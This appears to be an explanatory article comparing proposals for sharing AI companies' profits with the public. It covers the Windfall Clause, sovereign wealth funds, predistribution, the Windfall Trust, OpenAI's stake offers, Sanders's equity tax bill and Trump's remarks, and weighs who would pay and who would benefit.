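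A ruling in favour of the national tax would leave the 96% of people who live outside the United States with nothing. If the tax raised $488 billion and the government divided it among 340 million Americans, each would get about $1,400. The same sum divided among everyone in the world would come to $61 each.

One solution would be to reduce the clause payment only by the amount of tax that governments shared worldwide. If the firm paid $300 billion in global tax, it would still owe the distributor $188 billion. A national tax spent at home would not reduce the payment, although the firm might fairly complain about paying twice.

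### Owning part of the companies

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, such as the one in which Norway saves its oil money. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a version for AI called the Sovereign Automation Fund. A government or nonprofit would acquire shares in AI companies and give the dividends to some group of people, perhaps everyone in the world. Members of the group would also vote on how to use the shares, but could not sell their votes.

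Unlike the clause, this would give the public some control over AI. The clause would also have little effect on signatories until they were rich enough to resist it, whereas this arrangement would take effect at once. Companies would get used to it while they were still small, and later investors would know about it when they bought shares.

But an immediate transfer costs a company much more than a small chance of a distant payment. Buying the shares would also be expensive. A 10% stake in OpenAI would cost $85 billion at the valuation given in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

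A company's directors could also block the purchase with a "poison pill", a rule that typically lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if one buyer's stake reaches a set threshold, often 10% to 15%. O'Keefe and colleagues thought Alphabet's share structure made it impossible to buy a meaningful stake, and warned that owning large parts of several competitors could raise antitrust problems.

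A government could avoid some of these obstacles by taking the shares. The Oxford report predicted intense political opposition and said American courts might require the government to compensate the company. It left open combining the two ideas, with the clause supplying the money and a fund of this kind distributing it.

### Sharing ownership before the windfall

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause would share the money too late. Huang co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which works to make new technologies more democratic, and now also does research at Anthropic. Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the Oxford report.

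Their first essay, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, shares the clause's aim of planning ahead and its concern that AI could concentrate wealth. It rejects waiting for a windfall, because a company that earned 1% of world output would have enough power to overturn or ignore its promise, and because the payments would not change the forces that kept producing inequality. Huang and Manning prefer "predistribution", which means giving people skills, tools and assets early enough to prevent extreme inequality.

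The essay understates how much the clause would require. A company with profits equal to 10% of world output would owe 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of its profits, but the essay says it would donate about 1.81% of its profits. The mistake does not affect the objection about timing.

Huang and Manning also doubted that governments would let a company grow so large. They pointed out that the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world GDP at its peak in the 1970s and was later broken up. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered this possibility and argued that American antitrust law forbids a monopoly only if the company used anticompetitive conduct to get or keep it, so a developer that won by having the best AI might be safe.

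Huang and Manning's essay *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* gives examples of what governments could do early. They could treat computing power as a public utility and give every citizen a basic allowance of it. They could ask AI companies for shares in proportion to the publicly funded research the companies had used. A trucking company might give shares to a public fund in return for permission to run driverless trucks, and the fund could help the drivers who lost their jobs. Unlike the Windfall Clause, this bargain offers the company something it needs now.

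They also argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' taxes. If AI companies produced most of the wealth and everyone else lived on payments, people would have little power to stop the government from cutting those payments. This is a serious problem for both the clause and a public fund that pays dividends. It is less serious if people own assets that a government cannot easily take away.

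The case for predistribution is strongest if AI replaces only some human work. If machines could do nearly every job, training people to use AI would no longer help them earn a living. Huang and Manning reply that people could still own AI assets and have AI work for them, but in that case ownership would matter much more than training.

Early ownership also does not guarantee lasting equality. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold the vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers became extremely rich. Yelizarova, who gives this example in *The Missing Institution*, attributes better results in Czechoslovakia to public education and a more stable economy. A rule against selling the shares would prevent a repeat of what happened in Russia, but people could not then cash them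 in during an emergency.

Predistribution also lacks the clause's main attraction, its low cost to the people who must agree to it, because someone has to pay for schools, computers and shares before AI has produced the wealth. Huang and Manning think these early investments would achieve more than later payments, but they accept that redistribution may still be necessary.

### The Windfall Trust

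The Windfall Trust began as an attempt to create the recipient that the clause lacked. The Future of Life Institute, whose staff had helped O'Keefe with the trust sketched in the 2020 report, researched a fund in which everyone on Earth would own a share. According to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the fund would first pay the most economically vulnerable people and eventually guarantee a minimum income worldwide. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

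Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the trust, kept the idea of a global dividend but looked for other ways to fund it. She wrote that the original clause was "likely insufficient" because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. Any new version would need tighter definitions, stronger enforcement and outside pressure.

Yelizarova suggests shares in AI companies, taxes on AI-driven gains, and a levy on companies that replace much of their workforce with AI. AI developers would require these companies to pay the levy as a condition of using their best systems. The levy would reach companies that profit from AI without building it, few of which would ever earn a windfall. But a developer that dropped the condition could win customers from its rivals, and Yelizarova acknowledges that the scheme could collapse as soon as it became inconvenient.

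She gives two examples of funds that pay dividends. Alaska typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from its oil revenue, but the state can reduce the payments when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. In both cases a government controls the income and can write the rules, but a global fund would have no such government.

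The trust has since shifted to helping governments. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI and announces further tools for governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls the organisation a "policy accelerator", and IACC's *Adrian Brown* lists lost jobs, concentrated wealth and shrinking tax revenue among the trust's concerns. The trust still wants to spread the gains from AI widely, but its plans no longer depend on companies volunteering their profits.

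### International benefit sharing

Research on international benefit sharing treats the clause as one option among many. Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to the benefits of AI. Companies and governments could share the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, or money.

Money is the most flexible form of benefit, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Access to AI may spread without subsidies. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, moderate use of a leading model through its developer's paid interface cost about $18 a month, or 9% of average output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But prices were falling quickly, and people could already download good models for free. If that continues, subsidies might pay for access that people would soon have anyway.

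Dennis and colleagues agree with the Oxford team that companies are more likely to make clear promises before they have large profits. They are less confident than the Oxford team that companies will do so voluntarily or that directors can justify it, since the payments could outweigh any gain in reputation. The Oxford team's legal defence does weaken once a windfall looks close.

They also describe public alternatives. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or they could join companies in paying into a global fund. A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to people in many countries. Those shares would probably gain value as AI became more disruptive, so this fund would act as a kind of insurance. But it would need money at the start and would lose value if the companies failed.

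Companies would make payments under the clause because a contract required them to, while governments may share benefits for strategic reasons. In their research summary, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest that a leading country might share benefits to win allies, persuade others to adopt safety rules or make losing an AI race seem less damaging. These motives could lead governments to share when generosity would not. But a country that depended on the benefits could find it hard to refuse the donor's demands.

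Money alone would also disappoint countries that want their own AI industries. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) use the Windfall Clause as an example of sharing benefits deliberately rather than waiting for markets to spread them. They discuss both approaches in the context of the rivalry between the United States and China.

### OpenAI's proposals

In 2026 the idea of sharing AI profits entered mainstream American politics, mostly as public ownership. OpenAI published policy ideas on 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). One was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens.

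OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to decide who would finance the fund. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been more specific in 2021. In an essay that Yelizarova cites, he proposed requiring large corporations to give shares to a public fund that would pay every American citizen each year.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses and stopped accepting new ones. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that the paper appeared while OpenAI faced growing competition and pressure from its planned stock market listing.

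A more definite offer emerged in July. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks with the administration about public ownership. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, summarised a Financial Times report that Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% as well. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the stake at 1% to 5% and said the company had discussed the plan with White House officials for more than a year.

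At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. Those amounts are the value of the whole stake, not a yearly payment. In late October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips wrote that AI companies had only "begun sketching plans" to share their wealth, although Anthropic had already promised shares to its own fund.

### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger and compulsory transfer. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that the resulting sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The president would nominate a commission of seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress,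 and the Senate would confirm the nominees. The commission would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that it thought would hurt the public.

Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The tax would also apply to companies that passed the threshold later, including those founded after the law took effect. The Windfall Clause would bind a new company only if it signed.

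Because of the threshold, a company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. Investors in a start-up would expect to lose half their stake if it succeeded. A gradual scale like the one in the Oxford schedule would reduce this problem.

The promised dividend would also be harder to pay than it sounds. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, but many AI companies pay no dividends and some make losses. To pay the dividend, the fund might have to sell five percent of its shares each year, which would reduce the public's ownership. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would still lose money and its dividends would shrink.

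Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. He also argues that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies in effect that the public has a prior claim to AI too, because developers built it on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Courts might still have to decide whether the transfer was a tax or a seizure that required compensation.

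The bill would also take shares from existing public-benefit arrangements if all shareholders lost the same proportion of their shares. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 13%, and the stake held by Anthropic's fund would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

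### Trump's "contribution"

President Donald Trump also supported some form of public share. He described making Americans partners in the AI revolution as "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Stan reported the same week that Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving the public equity, but that no legal mechanism existed. Trump had ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, though DeHaven points out that an executive order cannot create one.

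On 6 July Trump said that technology companies would make "a contribution to the people of our country". *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (Chow, 2026) reports that he declined to explain what form it would take, so his remark set no amount, payment date or list of companies.

### Who would pay and who would benefit

The table compares these proposals with the Windfall Clause.

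| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | People abroad | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A signatory that earns very large profits | Whoever the distributor chooses to help | Included | Only after a firm signs |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not decided | Every American citizen | Not included | Not decided |
| Altman's 5% | OpenAI and, if they agree, other leading AI companies | The American public | Not included | Presented as a donation |
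| Sanders's bill | Shareholders of AI companies above the threshold | Everyone in America | Not included | Yes |
| Trump's contribution | AI companies, not named | "The people of our country" | Not included | Unclear |

The size of the public's share varies greatly. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% of its shares instead of 50%, the fund would be worth about $700 billion. A 5% dividend would then pay each American about $100 a year.

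A company could rationally give away a small stake to avoid losing a larger one. Suppose it saw a 20% chance that Congress would take half its shares. Giving away 5% would leave its owners better off on average if the gift reduced that chance to below about 10.5%. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making profits. A government that owned shares would have a reason to protect the companies from all three. But OpenAI's talks reportedly began long before Sanders introduced his bill, so the bill cannot explain why they started.

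None of the four American proposals would pay people in other countries, a limitation O'Keefe and colleagues had predicted for national taxes. OpenAI's paper says solutions "must ultimately be global", but the fund it proposes would pay only citizens. Sanders's bill could even cost foreigners money, since investors such as Japan's SoftBank own shares in American AI companies.

Sanders's argument applies to more people than his bill would benefit. If AI belongs partly to the public because developers built it on humanity's knowledge, people in Kenya and Brazil have a claim too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend a similar claim in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, arguing that everyone is morally entitled to material benefits from advanced technology, including people who did not help to develop it.

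They give five overlapping arguments because they do not think any single one is decisive. The argument from human rights, for example, is strong when people lack food or medicine but loses its force once everyone's basic needs are met. It also leaves open whether governments or technology companies have a duty to provide the benefits. The argument from shared knowledge is closer to Sanders's, and it gives no obvious reason to share the benefits only within one country.

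Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not say how to organise the sharing. If Sanders's fund divided its $350 billion among everyone in the world, each person would get about $44 a year. American voters would have to accept that amount instead of more than $1,000 each.
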